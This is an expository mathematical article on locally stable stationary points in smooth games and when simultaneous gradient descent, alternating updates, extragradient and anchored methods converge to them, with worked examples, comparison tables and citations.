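# Locally stable stationary points in smooth games, and when simultaneous gradient descent reaches them

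## What a locally stable stationary point is, and why it attracts

A smooth game is a mathematical model in which each of several players controls some real numbers and tries to minimize its own loss. Each loss depends smoothly on all the players' numbers, so one player's progress can undo another's. In simultaneous gradient descent, all the players repeatedly take a small step down the gradient of their own loss at the same time. A locally stable stationary point, or LSSP, is a point where this process stays put and to which it returns after a small disturbance, provided the steps are short enough.

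A game with one player is ordinary minimisation, where gradient descent reaches a local minimum under broad conditions. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that this guarantee fails once several losses interact. Its leading example is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learn against each other. A generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell this data from real data. Whenever one network improves, the other's loss changes. The pair may settle or may cycle forever, and the point where it settles need not be an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. The same difficulty arises when several learning agents share an environment, one of the settings that motivated *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018).

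### The game and its Jacobian

Number the players i = 1, …, n. Player i chooses a real vector zᵢ, and z stands for all these vectors together. Player i's loss fᵢ(z) is twice continuously differentiable. The game vector field v(z) lists each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. Simultaneous gradient descent is then the update

z_next = z − ηv(z),

where the positive number η is the step size. For infinitely small steps it turns into a differential equation, the gradient dynamics dz/dt = −v(z). A stationary point is a point where v is zero, so that no player moves.

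How the players behave near a stationary point depends on the game Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of v. Each diagonal block is one player's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that player's loss in their own parameters. The other blocks describe how the players affect one another. J is symmetric everywhere exactly when v is the gradient of a single function, and then the game amounts to minimising that function. In most games J is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues (the numbers λ for which Ju = λu has a nonzero solution u) can be complex.

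A small game with two players and one number each shows all of this. Let

f₁(x, y) = ½x² + xy − ⅓x³ and f₂(x, y) = ½y² − xy,

where the first player chooses x and the second chooses y. Differentiating f₁ in x and f₂ in y gives v = (x + y − x², y − x). Written row by row, the Jacobian is J = [[1 − 2x, 1], [−1, 1]]. The off-diagonal entries have opposite signs: a larger y pushes x down, while a larger x pulls y up, so the players chase each other. For v to vanish, y must equal x and 2x must equal x². The game therefore has two stationary points, (0, 0) and (2, 2).

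### Equilibria and stable points

In game theory, a point is a local Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its own loss by slightly changing only its own parameters. Every such point is stationary, because a player with a nonzero gradient could lower its loss by taking a small step against the gradient.

A differential Nash equilibrium is a version of local Nash equilibrium that one can check with derivatives. It is a stationary point where every player's own Hessian is positive definite, so each player's loss curves upwards in every direction that player controls. Every such point is a local Nash equilibrium, but a local Nash equilibrium need not be a differential one, because a loss can have a minimum where its curvature is zero in some direction. Mazumdar and colleagues cite Ratliff and coauthors for the result that in almost all smooth games every local Nash equilibrium is a differential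 one, although the exceptions include some of the field's favourite examples.

We can also pick out points by where the dynamics go. A locally stable stationary point (LSSP) is a stationary point at which every eigenvalue of J has positive real part. The name comes from *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019), which takes the definition from a theorem in Ferdinand Verhulst's textbook *Nonlinear Differential Equations and Dynamical Systems*. Mazumdar and colleagues had already used the same condition under the name "locally asymptotically stable equilibrium". In the textbook's seventh chapter, *Stability by linearisation*, Verhulst (1990) dates the first rigorous justifications of the method to around 1900 and credits Poincaré and Lyapunov.

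In the small game, J at (0, 0) is [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], with eigenvalues 1 + i and 1 − i. Both have real part 1, so the origin is an LSSP. It is also a differential Nash equilibrium, because both diagonal entries are 1. At (2, 2) the first diagonal entry is −3, so the first player is at a local maximum of its own loss and the point is not a Nash equilibrium. The eigenvalues there are −1 + √3 and −1 − √3, about 0.73 and −2.73, and the negative one means the point is not an LSSP either.

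The two notions agree in this game, but in general neither implies the other. Whether a stationary point is a differential Nash equilibrium depends only on the diagonal blocks of J, whereas its local stability depends on the eigenvalues of J, which also depend on the interaction blocks. Berard and colleagues distinguish static stability, which concerns one player's loss while the other player holds still, from dynamic stability, which concerns both players in motion. Govindaraju and Pandey (2021), in *IFT 6756*, their notes on a lecture by Gauthier Gidel, a co-author of Berard's paper, explain the difference with a rotating saddle. A ball would roll off the saddle if it stood still, but can stay on it if the other player's moves rotate it at the right speed.

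### Why nearby trajectories converge

The definition mentions only eigenvalues at one point, so it takes an argument to get from there to the behaviour of a whole neighbourhood. Shift the coordinates so that the LSSP lies at zero, and write J for the Jacobian at that point. Then

v(z) = Jz + r(z),

where the remainder r(z) is small compared with z when z is small. Linearisation means dropping the remainder and studying dz/dt = −Jz, whose solution is z(t) = e^(−Jt) z(0).

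If u is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ = a + ib, the solution that starts at u is e^(−λt)u = e^(−at)(cos bt − i sin bt)u. So a sets the rate of decay and b sets the speed of rotation. Since J is real, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which the real trajectories spiral. At the origin of the small game, a and b are both 1, so one full turn takes 2π units of time, and the distance to the origin shrinks by a factor of about 535 per turn.

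Berard and colleagues state this as a proposition for Jacobians that are diagonalisable, meaning that their eigenvectors span the whole space: a positive real eigenvalue gives pure attraction, a pair with zero real part gives pure rotation, and any other complex pair with positive real part gives both. (Anyone who checks their proof should know that its opening differential equation lacks a minus sign, which the solution on the next line has.) If J is not diagonalisable, powers of t appear in front of the exponentials. The exponentials still win in the end. So for any rate c below the smallest real part there is a constant C such that

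|e^(−Jt)z| ≤ C e^(−ct)|z|

for every z and all later times t.

The constant C can be larger than 1, in which case a trajectory of the linear system may move away from the point before approaching it. This complicates the next step, because the linear formula holds only approximately in the real game, and only near the point. A trajectory that first moves away might leave the region where the approximation is accurate.

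Aleksandr Lyapunov's remedy was to measure closeness by something other than distance. Logemann and Ryan recount that the method stood at the centre of Soviet stability theory while scientists in the West took it up only at the end of the 1950s, more than sixty years after its publication. Today it is standard course material. For an LSSP the right measure is

V(z) = zᵀPz, with P = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Jᵀt) e^(−Jt) dt.

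V(z) is the squared distance from the stationary point, added up along the entire linear trajectory that starts at z. The integral converges because the exponentials decay, and V is positive for every z except zero. The integrand has the derivative −(Jᵀe^(−Jᵀt)e^(−Jt) + e^(−Jᵀt)e^(−Jt)J). Integrating that from zero to infinity gives

JᵀP + PJ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. In practice one finds P by solving this linear equation and never touches the integral.

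Now follow V along a trajectory of the actual game, remainder included:

dV/dt = −2zᵀPv(z) = −zᵀ(JᵀP + PJ)z − 2zᵀPr(z) = −|z|² − 2zᵀPr(z).

Let p_max and p_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. Because r(z) is small compared with z, there is a radius ρ within which |r(z)| is at most |z|/(4p_max). There the last term can cancel no more than half of the first, so dV/dt ≤ −½|z|². Since V(z) ≤ p_max|z|², it follows that dV/dt ≤ −V/(2p_max). So V decays exponentially, and the distance with it:

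|z(t)| ≤ √(p_max/p_min) · e^(−t/(4p_max)) · |z(0)|.

The set of points with V(z) < p_min ρ² lies within the radius ρ, and a trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V only falls along the trajectory. This also rules out detours beyond the radius. The whole set therefore belongs to the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the dynamics converge to the LSSP. The lecture chapter *Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* gives the general principle as Lyapunov's second stability theorem: a fixed point attracts if some function has its minimum there and falls strictly along all nearby trajectories.

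The argument also gives an explicit value for ρ. If J changes by at most K|z| (in matrix norm) between the stationary point and z, then |r(z)| ≤ ½K|z|², and one can take ρ = 1/(2Kp_max). The guaranteed basin is therefore small when the game's curvature changes quickly or its linear trajectories converge slowly.

For the small game, the equation for P has the solution P = ½I, and K is 2, so the recipe guarantees a disc of radius ½ around the origin. A direct calculation gives a larger disc. With V = ½(x² + y²), dV/dt = −(x² + y²) + x³, which is negative everywhere in the disc of radius 1 except at its centre, so every trajectory that starts inside that disc converges to the origin. The true basin is larger still, but it is not the whole plane, because (2, 2) is also a stationary point and the first player's parameter diverges to infinity from (3, 0). The eigenvalue condition guarantees convergence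 from some neighbourhood of the origin but does not determine its size.

### Eigenvalues with negative or zero real part

A single eigenvalue with negative real part a makes the stationary point unstable, whatever the other eigenvalues are. In the linear system, the corresponding component grows like e^(|a|t), and near the point the remainder cannot prevent this growth. Suitable coordinates separate the growing components from the others. If the growing components dominate at the start of a trajectory, they continue to dominate, and the trajectory moves away exponentially until it leaves the neighbourhood. Such trajectories start arbitrarily close to the stationary point.

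Some trajectories can still converge there. If J has eigenvalues with negative and with positive real parts, and none with zero real part, the point is a strict saddle of the dynamics. Trajectories approach it along a surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues with positive real part. At (2, 2) in the small game, this surface is a curve. A random starting point has probability zero of lying on the surface. Mazumdar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for simultaneous gradient descent with finite steps. If the norm of the game's Jacobian is bounded by L and every player's step size is below 1/L, the set of starting points from which the players converge to strict saddles has volume zero.

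When some real part is exactly zero and none is negative, linearisation can't determine whether the point attracts, because that depends on the higher-order terms it drops. In a one-player game, for example, the losses x⁴ and −x⁴ both give J = 0 at the origin, but the gradient dynamics converge to the origin for the first and move away from it for the second. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018), Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin show that two versions of a toy GAN with one parameter on each side have the same pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues at their equilibrium. With the original generator loss, trajectories stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, but with the modified loss that practitioners often prefer, they converge to it, with a distance that falls only like 1/√t. The definition of an LSSP excludes all such borderline cases, including those that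 attract.

### Finite steps

Simultaneous gradient descent takes finite steps, which can overshoot. One step applies the map F(z) = z − ηv(z), whose Jacobian at the stationary point is I − ηJ. If λ is an eigenvalue of J, then 1 − ηλ is an eigenvalue of I − ηJ. Each step multiplies the corresponding component by 1 − ηλ, so the iteration converges when every |1 − ηλ| is below 1.

The same holds for the nonlinear map by a classical result, Ostrowski's theorem. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) uses this theorem to treat games with any number of players. The reasoning behind it resembles Lyapunov's. If all eigenvalues of a matrix have absolute value below 1, we can choose a measure of length under which the matrix shortens every nonzero vector, and close to the fixed point the remainder is too small to undo the shortening.

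It remains to turn the condition into a bound on η. With λ = a + ib,

|1 − ηλ|² = (1 − ηa)² + η²b² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²),

which is below 1 exactly when

η < 2a/(a² + b²) = 2Re(λ)/|λ|².

This must hold for every eigenvalue of J, so η must be below the smallest of the bounds. Letcher and colleagues derive the bound in this form. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* has the same bound with the opposite sign convention, in which stable eigenvalues have negative real parts. If all the real parts are positive, so are all the bounds, and the smallest bound is positive because J has finitely many eigenvalues. Every LSSP therefore attracts simultaneous gradient descent for all small enough η. If some real part is zero or negative, no η brings all the factors below 1, because |1 − ηλ| is at least 1 for that eigenvalue at every step size.

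Simultaneous gradient descent with step size η converges locally when every eigenvalue λ lies inside a certain disc of radius 1/η in the complex plane. The disc lies to the right of the imaginary axis and touches it at zero. As η shrinks, the disc grows, and in the limit it covers the entire right half of the plane. An eigenvalue close to the imaginary axis but far from zero is inside only when the disc is very large, so strong coupling between the players, which produces large imaginary parts, requires very small steps.

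At the origin of the small game, |λ|² is 2 and the bound is η < 1. With η = ½, each factor has absolute value 0.71. Starting at (0.5, 0.5), two steps on the full nonlinear game reach (0.125, 0.5) and then about (−0.18, 0.31), and the distance to the origin falls from 0.71 to 0.52 to 0.36. With η = 1.2, the absolute value is 1.22, so the same LSSP repels.

A safe general choice for the step size η is the smallest value of Re(1/λ) over all the eigenvalues, which is half the upper bound. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) takes its convergence guarantee at this step size from earlier work by Gidel and coauthors. With this choice, η|λ|² is at most a for each eigenvalue, so the formula above gives |1 − ηλ|² ≤ 1 − ηa. In the long run, the error then shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Mazumdar and colleagues state a weaker rate at one point, with error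 proportional to 1/t after t steps, but the error shrinks geometrically at any constant step size below the bound.

All this assumes that the players share one learning rate η. Different rates scale the rows of J differently, which can move its eigenvalues across the imaginary axis.

### The symmetric part, and other meanings of "stable"

Several influential papers define stability without eigenvalues of J, and a reader who moves between them will find the same word attached to different sets of points. Most of the differences come down to one matrix. Any J splits into a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ). Because zᵀAz is always zero, the linear dynamics satisfy

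d|z|²/dt = −2zᵀSz.

So S alone determines whether the distance to the stationary point is falling at a given instant, but whether it falls in the long run depends on the eigenvalues of J.

If S is positive definite, every eigenvalue of J has positive real part, so the point is an LSSP. This is because, for an eigenvector u of J with length 1, the real part of its eigenvalue equals u*Su, where u* is the conjugate transpose of u, and this value lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) uses a refinement of this fact. The eigenvalues of J lie in its numerical range, the set of all values u*Ju for unit vectors u, and in two-player games they also lie in a smaller set, the quadratic numerical range.

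In a zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium is an LSSP. One player minimises a function f and the other maximises it, so the two interaction blocks of J are negative transposes of each other and cancel in S. S is therefore block-diagonal, with the players' own Hessians as its blocks. At a differential Nash equilibrium these Hessians are positive definite, so S is too, which makes the point an LSSP. Mazumdar and colleagues prove this result and show by example that its converse is false.

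Outside the zero-sum case, S can have a negative eigenvalue at a point that attracts. For example, let f₁ = ½x² + 4xy and f₂ = ½y², so that J is [[1, 4], [0, 1]] everywhere. Both eigenvalues of J are 1, so the origin is an LSSP, and both diagonal entries are 1, so it is also a differential Nash equilibrium. But S is [[1, 2], [2, 1]], with eigenvalues 3 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 has eigenvector (1, −1), and starting from that point the dynamics give y(t) = −e^(−t) and x(t) = (1 + 4t)e^(−t). The distance to the origin starts at 1.41, rises to 1.95 at about t = 0.68, returns to its initial value at about t = 1.73, and falls to 0.14 by t = 5. The distance rises at first because the first player's gradient, x + 4y, weights y four times as heavily as x, which pushes x away from 0 until y has shrunk enough. The second player's gradient doesn't depend on x, so y shrinks throughout.

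The equation for P gives the Lyapunov function V = ½x² − 2xy + 4.5y², which equals 7 at the start and falls at the rate |z|² throughout, even during the detour. The detour is more abrupt with finite steps. With η = 1, the players jump from (1, −1) to (4, 0), almost three times as far from the origin, and then land exactly on the origin.

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines a stationary point as stable if S is positive semidefinite (no negative eigenvalues) throughout a neighbourhood. By that definition, this origin is not stable. When S is positive definite, the condition is strictly stronger than being an LSSP. Unlike the eigenvalue condition, it also guarantees that the point is a local Nash equilibrium. The players' own Hessians are diagonal blocks of S, so they too are positive semidefinite nearby, which makes each player's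 loss convex in that player's own parameters there.

Some of the same researchers soon changed the definition. Letcher and colleagues dropped the condition on the neighbourhood and required only that J be invertible and S positive semidefinite at the point itself. They argued that the old condition was needlessly restrictive, that their theorems never used it, and that it spoiled the analogy with local minima. They kept the new definition in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, which shows that a stable point need not be a local Nash equilibrium. With the losses x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is stable in the new sense, yet the first player can lower its loss by making x slightly negative. The new definition also deliberately counts the origin of the zero-sum game xy as stable, although the gradient dynamics only circle around it. This is reasonable for the definition's intended use as a target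 for better algorithms, but it is wrong as a prediction of what plain gradient descent will do.

*A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) still uses this convention and adds that S completely determines the local dissipation of the linear dynamics, while A contributes only rotation. That is correct at each instant, but over time rotation can carry a trajectory from an undamped direction into a damped one. In a zero-sum example from Govindaraju and Pandey, x minimises and y maximises x² − xy. The maximising player's loss has no curvature of its own, and S has eigenvalues 2 and 0, yet both eigenvalues of J = [[2, −1], [1, 0]] are 1, so the origin is an LSSP. According to *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games: Partial Curvature Generically Suffices* (2023), rotation normally helps in this way in min-max problems.

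*The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) uses a third convention, based on the discrete map for zero-sum games, there called gradient descent-ascent. A fixed point is stable if no eigenvalue of the map's Jacobian exceeds 1 in absolute value, and stable for the method if this holds for all small enough step sizes. By the calculation above, each λ must then either have positive real part or be zero. When J is invertible, the points that are stable for the method are exactly the LSSPs. When J has a zero eigenvalue, the definition admits points that may or may not attract, and Daskalakis and Panageas note that attraction follows only if all the absolute values are strictly below 1.

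The table compares the four definitions on six small games, each at the origin. It applies the criterion of Daskalakis and Panageas to games that are not zero-sum as well. The last column shows whether simultaneous gradient descent with small steps converges from all nearby starting points.

| Losses | LSSP | Balduzzi and colleagues | Letcher and colleagues | Daskalakis and Panageas | Attracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
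| ½x² + xy − ⅓x³ and ½y² − xy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ½x² + 4xy and ½y² | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| xy and −xy | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| x³ + xy and −xy | no | no | yes | no | no |
| x⁴ (one player) | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| −x⁴ (one player) | no | no | no | yes | no |

Every point marked "yes" in the LSSP column attracts, which is not true of any other column. The proof above shows that this holds for all LSSPs, not just the selected examples. The only attracting point not marked "yes" in the LSSP column is the one for x⁴, where convergence is slower than exponential.

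The definitions largely agree when J is normal, meaning that it commutes with its transpose. The real parts of its eigenvalues are then the eigenvalues of S, and the linear dynamics approach the point from the start, at a rate equal to the smallest real part, as *Bessel Function Analysis of Nesterov's ODE in N-Player Quadratic Games* (2026) confirms. The same paper shows that if a normal J has even one eigenvalue that is not real, Nesterov's dynamics, the continuous-time form of a popular momentum method for speeding up gradient descent, diverge from almost every starting point. For example, the Jacobian [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] at the origin of the first game in the table is normal, with eigenvalues 1 ± i. In the quadratic game with that Jacobian, plain gradient dynamics spiral in to the origin, while Nesterov's dynamics spiral out.

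## The product game xy, where the only equilibrium does not attract

In the zero-sum game f(x, y) = xy, one player chooses x to minimize the product and the other chooses y to maximize it. The origin is the only Nash equilibrium. If y is not zero, the first player can lower the product by changing x, and if x is not zero, the second player can raise it by changing y. At the origin, neither player can gain by moving alone, because the product stays zero.

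The game vector field is v = (y, −x), and its Jacobian is J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] everywhere. The eigenvalues of J solve λ² + 1 = 0, so they are ±i. Both have real part zero, so the origin is not an LSSP. If y learns τ times as fast as x, the eigenvalues become ±i√τ, which also have real part zero. In the higher-dimensional game xᵀBy, where x and y are vectors and B is a matrix, J is antisymmetric, and Govindaraju and Pandey prove that every eigenvalue of such a matrix has real part zero.

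Similar games arise in machine learning. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) obtain a game of this type from a GAN whose two networks are linear. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) give two reasons why GAN training converges badly, eigenvalues with zero real part and eigenvalues with large imaginary parts.

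### Circles in continuous time, spirals with finite steps

The gradient dynamics are dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. Along a trajectory, the derivative of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the point (x, y) circles the origin at a constant distance. It completes a turn every 2π units of time.

Simultaneous gradient descent moves from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). The new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

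With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, about 1.64, in 100 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) give a pictorial proof in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. The continuous trajectory follows a circle, but a finite step follows the tangent and so ends outside the circle. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter but don't reverse it. Over t units of time, or t/η steps, the distance grows by a factor of about e^(ηt/2). Shrinking the step size over time doesn't make the players converge to the origin either, because no step of any size brings them closer to it.

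Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, call this gap between the steps and the continuous dynamics discretisation drift. They compute it by looking for a modified differential equation that the finite steps follow more closely than they follow the original one. For simultaneous descent with equal learning rates, the modified equation is

dz/dt = −v(z) − (η/2)Jv(z),

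and its error per step is of order η³ instead of η². In the product game v = Jz and J² = −I, so the correction equals (η/2)z, a push straight outward. It reproduces the growth rate η/2 found above.

In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, Shugart and Altschuler (2025) examine whether the method can converge when the step sizes α for x and β for y differ and vary over time. One step multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ. If both step sizes are non-negative, or if they are equal, this factor is at least 1, so a patch of starting points cannot shrink to the origin. Constant step sizes of opposite sign shrink areas, but they stretch one direction while compressing another.

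The remaining option is a schedule in which a player sometimes steps in the wrong direction. For example, with step size h, y goes down its gradient instead of up in the first step, and x goes up instead of down in the second. The first step leads from (x, y) to (x − hy, y − hx), and the second leads to exactly ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y). With h = 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium falls to about 0.605 of its initial value in 100 steps.

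### Taking turns

A much more common change is to let the players alternate. First x moves, and then y responds to the new x:

x_next = x − ηy, y_next = y + ηx_next.

Many people also train neural networks this way, because it needs no copy of the old parameters. Bailey and colleagues show that a slightly deformed version of the squared distance, x² + y² − ηxy in the present notation, now stays exactly constant. For η below 2, this keeps the iterates on an ellipse around the origin, so they can neither diverge nor converge to the origin. (Their theorem also includes η = 2, but there the ellipse degenerates into two parallel lines, and the iterates can diverge along them.) With η = 0.1, the longest and shortest distances from the origin to the ellipse differ by only about 5%.

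Alternating updates also preserve areas. Together with the bounded orbits, this implies that almost every trajectory repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. In the modified equation of Rosca and colleagues, the drift from alternating updates pushes outward in x and inward in y at the same rate, η/2, and the two effects cancel over a full turn.

Bounded iterates have a useful by-product. Since each move of x equals −η times the current y, the moves add up to

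average of y over t steps = (x₀ − x_t)/(ηt).

The numerator stays bounded, so the average of y goes to zero like 1/t, and the same argument works for x. Under simultaneous updates, x_t grows exponentially, and Gidel and colleagues show that the averages also diverge.

Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, extend the result on averages to games in which the players choose probabilities. If an equilibrium gives every pure strategy a positive probability, the averaged strategies approach equilibrium at the rate 1/T with alternating updates and a small constant step size. In their numerical worst-case analysis, simultaneous updates appear to converge only at the rate 1/√T. Programmers of poker-playing systems had long used alternating updates without a proof that they speed up convergence, and these results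 help to explain the practice. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, likewise find that alternating versions of the usual gradient methods converge better than simultaneous ones.

In one of Rosca and colleagues' examples, convergence depends on whether the players update simultaneously or in turn. The example amounts to the zero-sum game f = 0.045(x² + y²) − xy with step size 0.2. They describe the underlying continuous dynamics as convergent, but with these numbers the eigenvalues are about ±0.996i, so the continuous trajectories are closed curves. Simultaneous updates spiral outward by about 2% per step. Alternating updates multiply areas by 1 − 0.018² per round and spiral inward, taking about 4,300 rounds to halve the distance to the equilibrium.

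### Looking ahead

Extragradient makes the players converge in the product game. Each player first computes where an ordinary step would lead and then moves from the original point, using the gradient at that look-ahead point:

z_next = z − ηv(z − ηv(z)).

Galina Korpelevich published the method in 1976. According to Gidel and colleagues, she credited Boris Polyak with the earlier idea of using extrapolated "prices" to stabilise a process.

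In a game with linear v, the update is z_next = (I − ηJ + η²J²)z, so it multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ + η²λ². At λ = ±i the squared absolute value of this multiplier is

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps. Geometrically, the gradient at the look-ahead point adds an inward pull to the tangential step, and this pull is twice as strong as the outward drift. The price is a second gradient evaluation per step, which optimistic methods avoid by reusing the previous one.

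Gidel and colleagues explain the method as an approximation to the implicit step z_next = z − ηv(z_next), which uses the gradient at the step's endpoint. In the product game, an implicit step divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η² for any step size η. But in general, an implicit step requires solving a system of nonlinear equations.

To find out which stationary points extragradient can reach in other games, separate the two roles of η. Keep η for the look-ahead and let the actual move have its own small step size ε. The method is then simultaneous descent with step size ε on the field v(z − ηv(z)). At a stationary point this field has the Jacobian J − ηJ², with eigenvalues λ − ηλ². For small ε, the iteration converges locally when all of these have positive real part. Since the real part of λ² is Re(λ)² − Im(λ)², the condition is

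Re(λ) − ηRe(λ)² + ηIm(λ)² > 0.

Govindaraju and Pandey derive this inequality and point out that the imaginary part, which does not affect whether a point is an LSSP, now contributes to stability. Every LSSP satisfies the inequality when η is small enough, as does any stationary point whose eigenvalues are purely imaginary and nonzero.

Some points that repel the gradient dynamics also satisfy the inequality. An eigenvalue with imaginary part 1 can satisfy it with a real part as low as about −η. For example, if f = xy − (c/2)(x² − y²) with a small positive c, J has eigenvalues −c ± i. At the origin, the minimising player is at a maximum along x and the maximising player is at a minimum along y, so each has the worst value nearby along its own coordinate. The continuous dynamics spiral away from the origin, but extragradient with η = 0.1 and a small enough ε converges to it for every c up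 to about 0.099.

When the two step sizes are equal, as in the standard method, the range is about half as large. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, give the exact test, which for equal steps is |1 − ηλ + η²λ²| < 1. If λ has imaginary part 1 and η is small, λ can have a real part as low as about −η/2 and still pass. In the example with η = 0.1, the distance falls by 17% over 100 steps when c = 0.03, but grows by 24% when c = 0.07.

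Zhang and colleagues prove that standard extragradient converges locally to every local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game where J is invertible, provided that η|λ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue λ of J. They also prove that making the actual step smaller relative to the look-ahead only enlarges the set of points that attract. In an extreme example from the product game, with a look-ahead of 10 and an actual step of 0.1, the inward pull cancels the current position completely, and the distance to the origin falls tenfold in each step. This works because v is exactly linear, so a gradient computed far from the origin is still reliable information about it.

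### When the higher-order terms decide

Since linearisation leaves the case of zero real parts open, two small higher-order terms are enough to make the equilibrium of the product game attract. Let

f(x, y) = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Now v = (y + x³, −x + y³). The origin is still the only stationary point and still a Nash equilibrium, and J at the origin has the same eigenvalues ±i, because the cubic terms have zero derivative there. Yet the squared distance r² = x² + y² now obeys

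d(r²)/dt = −2(x⁴ + y⁴).

The sum x⁴ + y⁴ always lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴. The derivative of r² is therefore between −2r⁴ and −r⁴, and integrating these bounds gives

1/√(1/r₀² + 2t) ≤ r(t) ≤ 1/√(1/r₀² + t),

where r₀ is the initial distance. Every trajectory converges to the origin, with a distance that falls like one over the square root of time. So this equilibrium attracts in continuous time although it is not an LSSP. If the two quartic terms swap signs, the eigenvalues stay the same and the trajectories spiral outward.

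Simultaneous descent with a constant step size does not inherit this convergence. One step changes r² by

−2η(x⁴ + y⁴) + η²|v|².

Close to the origin |v|² is approximately r². Because the players go round at nearly constant speed, we can replace x⁴ + y⁴ by its average over the circle of radius r. With x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ, the sum equals r⁴(¾ + ¼ cos 4θ), and its average is ¾r⁴. The average change of r² per step is then

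η²r² − (3/2)ηr⁴ = ηr²(η − (3/2)r²).

This is positive when r² is below 2η/3 and negative above it. The iterates therefore end up circling the origin at a radius of about √(2η/3), where the outward drift balances the inward pull of the quartic terms. At η = 0.06 this radius is about 0.2. Iterates that start closer to the origin move outward to the same circle. If they start very far away, at (10, 0) for example, the first step overshoots to x = −50 and they diverge.

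Halving the step size shrinks the circle by a factor of √2, but no constant step size removes it. Alternating updates do remove it, although they approximate the same differential equation as simultaneous updates. They keep x² + y² − ηxy constant in the plain product game, but here that quantity falls by about 2η(x⁴ + y⁴) per round, so for small η the iterates converge to the origin from anywhere nearby.

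### Guarantees for the last iterate

Both the product game and its quartic variant are convex-concave, meaning that f is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. For smooth games in this class, theorists have proved convergence without any condition on the eigenvalues. They usually also assume that an equilibrium exists and that v has a Lipschitz constant K, meaning that |v(z) − v(w)| is at most K|z − w|. The quartic variant meets the Lipschitz condition only on bounded regions. Older guarantees often concern the average of all iterates, which can converge while the players circle forever. Recent results concern the last iterate and usually use |v| to measure how close it is to a solution. In the product game, |v| equals the distance to the origin.

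One modification that achieves last-iterate convergence is anchoring, which pulls the players back towards their starting point z₀ with a force that fades over time:

z_next = z − α_t v(z) + β_t(z₀ − z).

*Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (Sohrabi, You and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is the same as a simultaneous step on the field v(z) + (β_t/α_t)(z − z₀). The added term raises the real part of every eigenvalue of J by β_t/α_t. In the product game the eigenvalues become β_t/α_t ± i, so the modified game has an LSSP, slightly away from the true equilibrium. As the pull fades, that point moves to the true equilibrium, and the iterates follow it.

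Ryu, Yuan and Yin proposed anchored descent-ascent in 2019 and proved rates for |v| arbitrarily close to 1/√t, but left open whether the method attains 1/√t itself. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does, for example with α_t = 1/(K√(t + 2)) and β_t = 2/(t + 2). An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

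The proof first shows that the iterates stay within a fixed distance of the equilibrium, then that consecutive iterates differ by at most a constant over t. The bound on |v| follows from these two facts by solving the update rule for v(z), where dividing by α_t multiplies the bound by a factor of order √t. In the product game, K is 1 and β_t/α_t is 2/√(t + 2), so after 10,000 steps the moving stable point is at about 2% of the initial distance from the equilibrium. Extragradient is far faster in this game, where it converges exponentially, but its general guarantee for convex-concave games is also only 1/√T after T steps.

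Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extend the result to games with constraints and compare the guarantees for the main methods. Combining anchoring with a look-ahead gives a rate of 1/T, which no method of this type can improve on across the whole class. The table also includes the method of Sohrabi and colleagues, which reaches 1/T with one new gradient per step.

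| Method | New gradients per step | Guaranteed order of \|v\| after T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous descent | 1 | none |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√T |
| Optimistic descent-ascent | 1 | 1/√T |
| Anchored descent-ascent | 1 | 1/√T |
| Extragradient with anchoring | 2 | 1/T |
| Sohrabi and colleagues' anchored optimistic method | 1 | 1/T |

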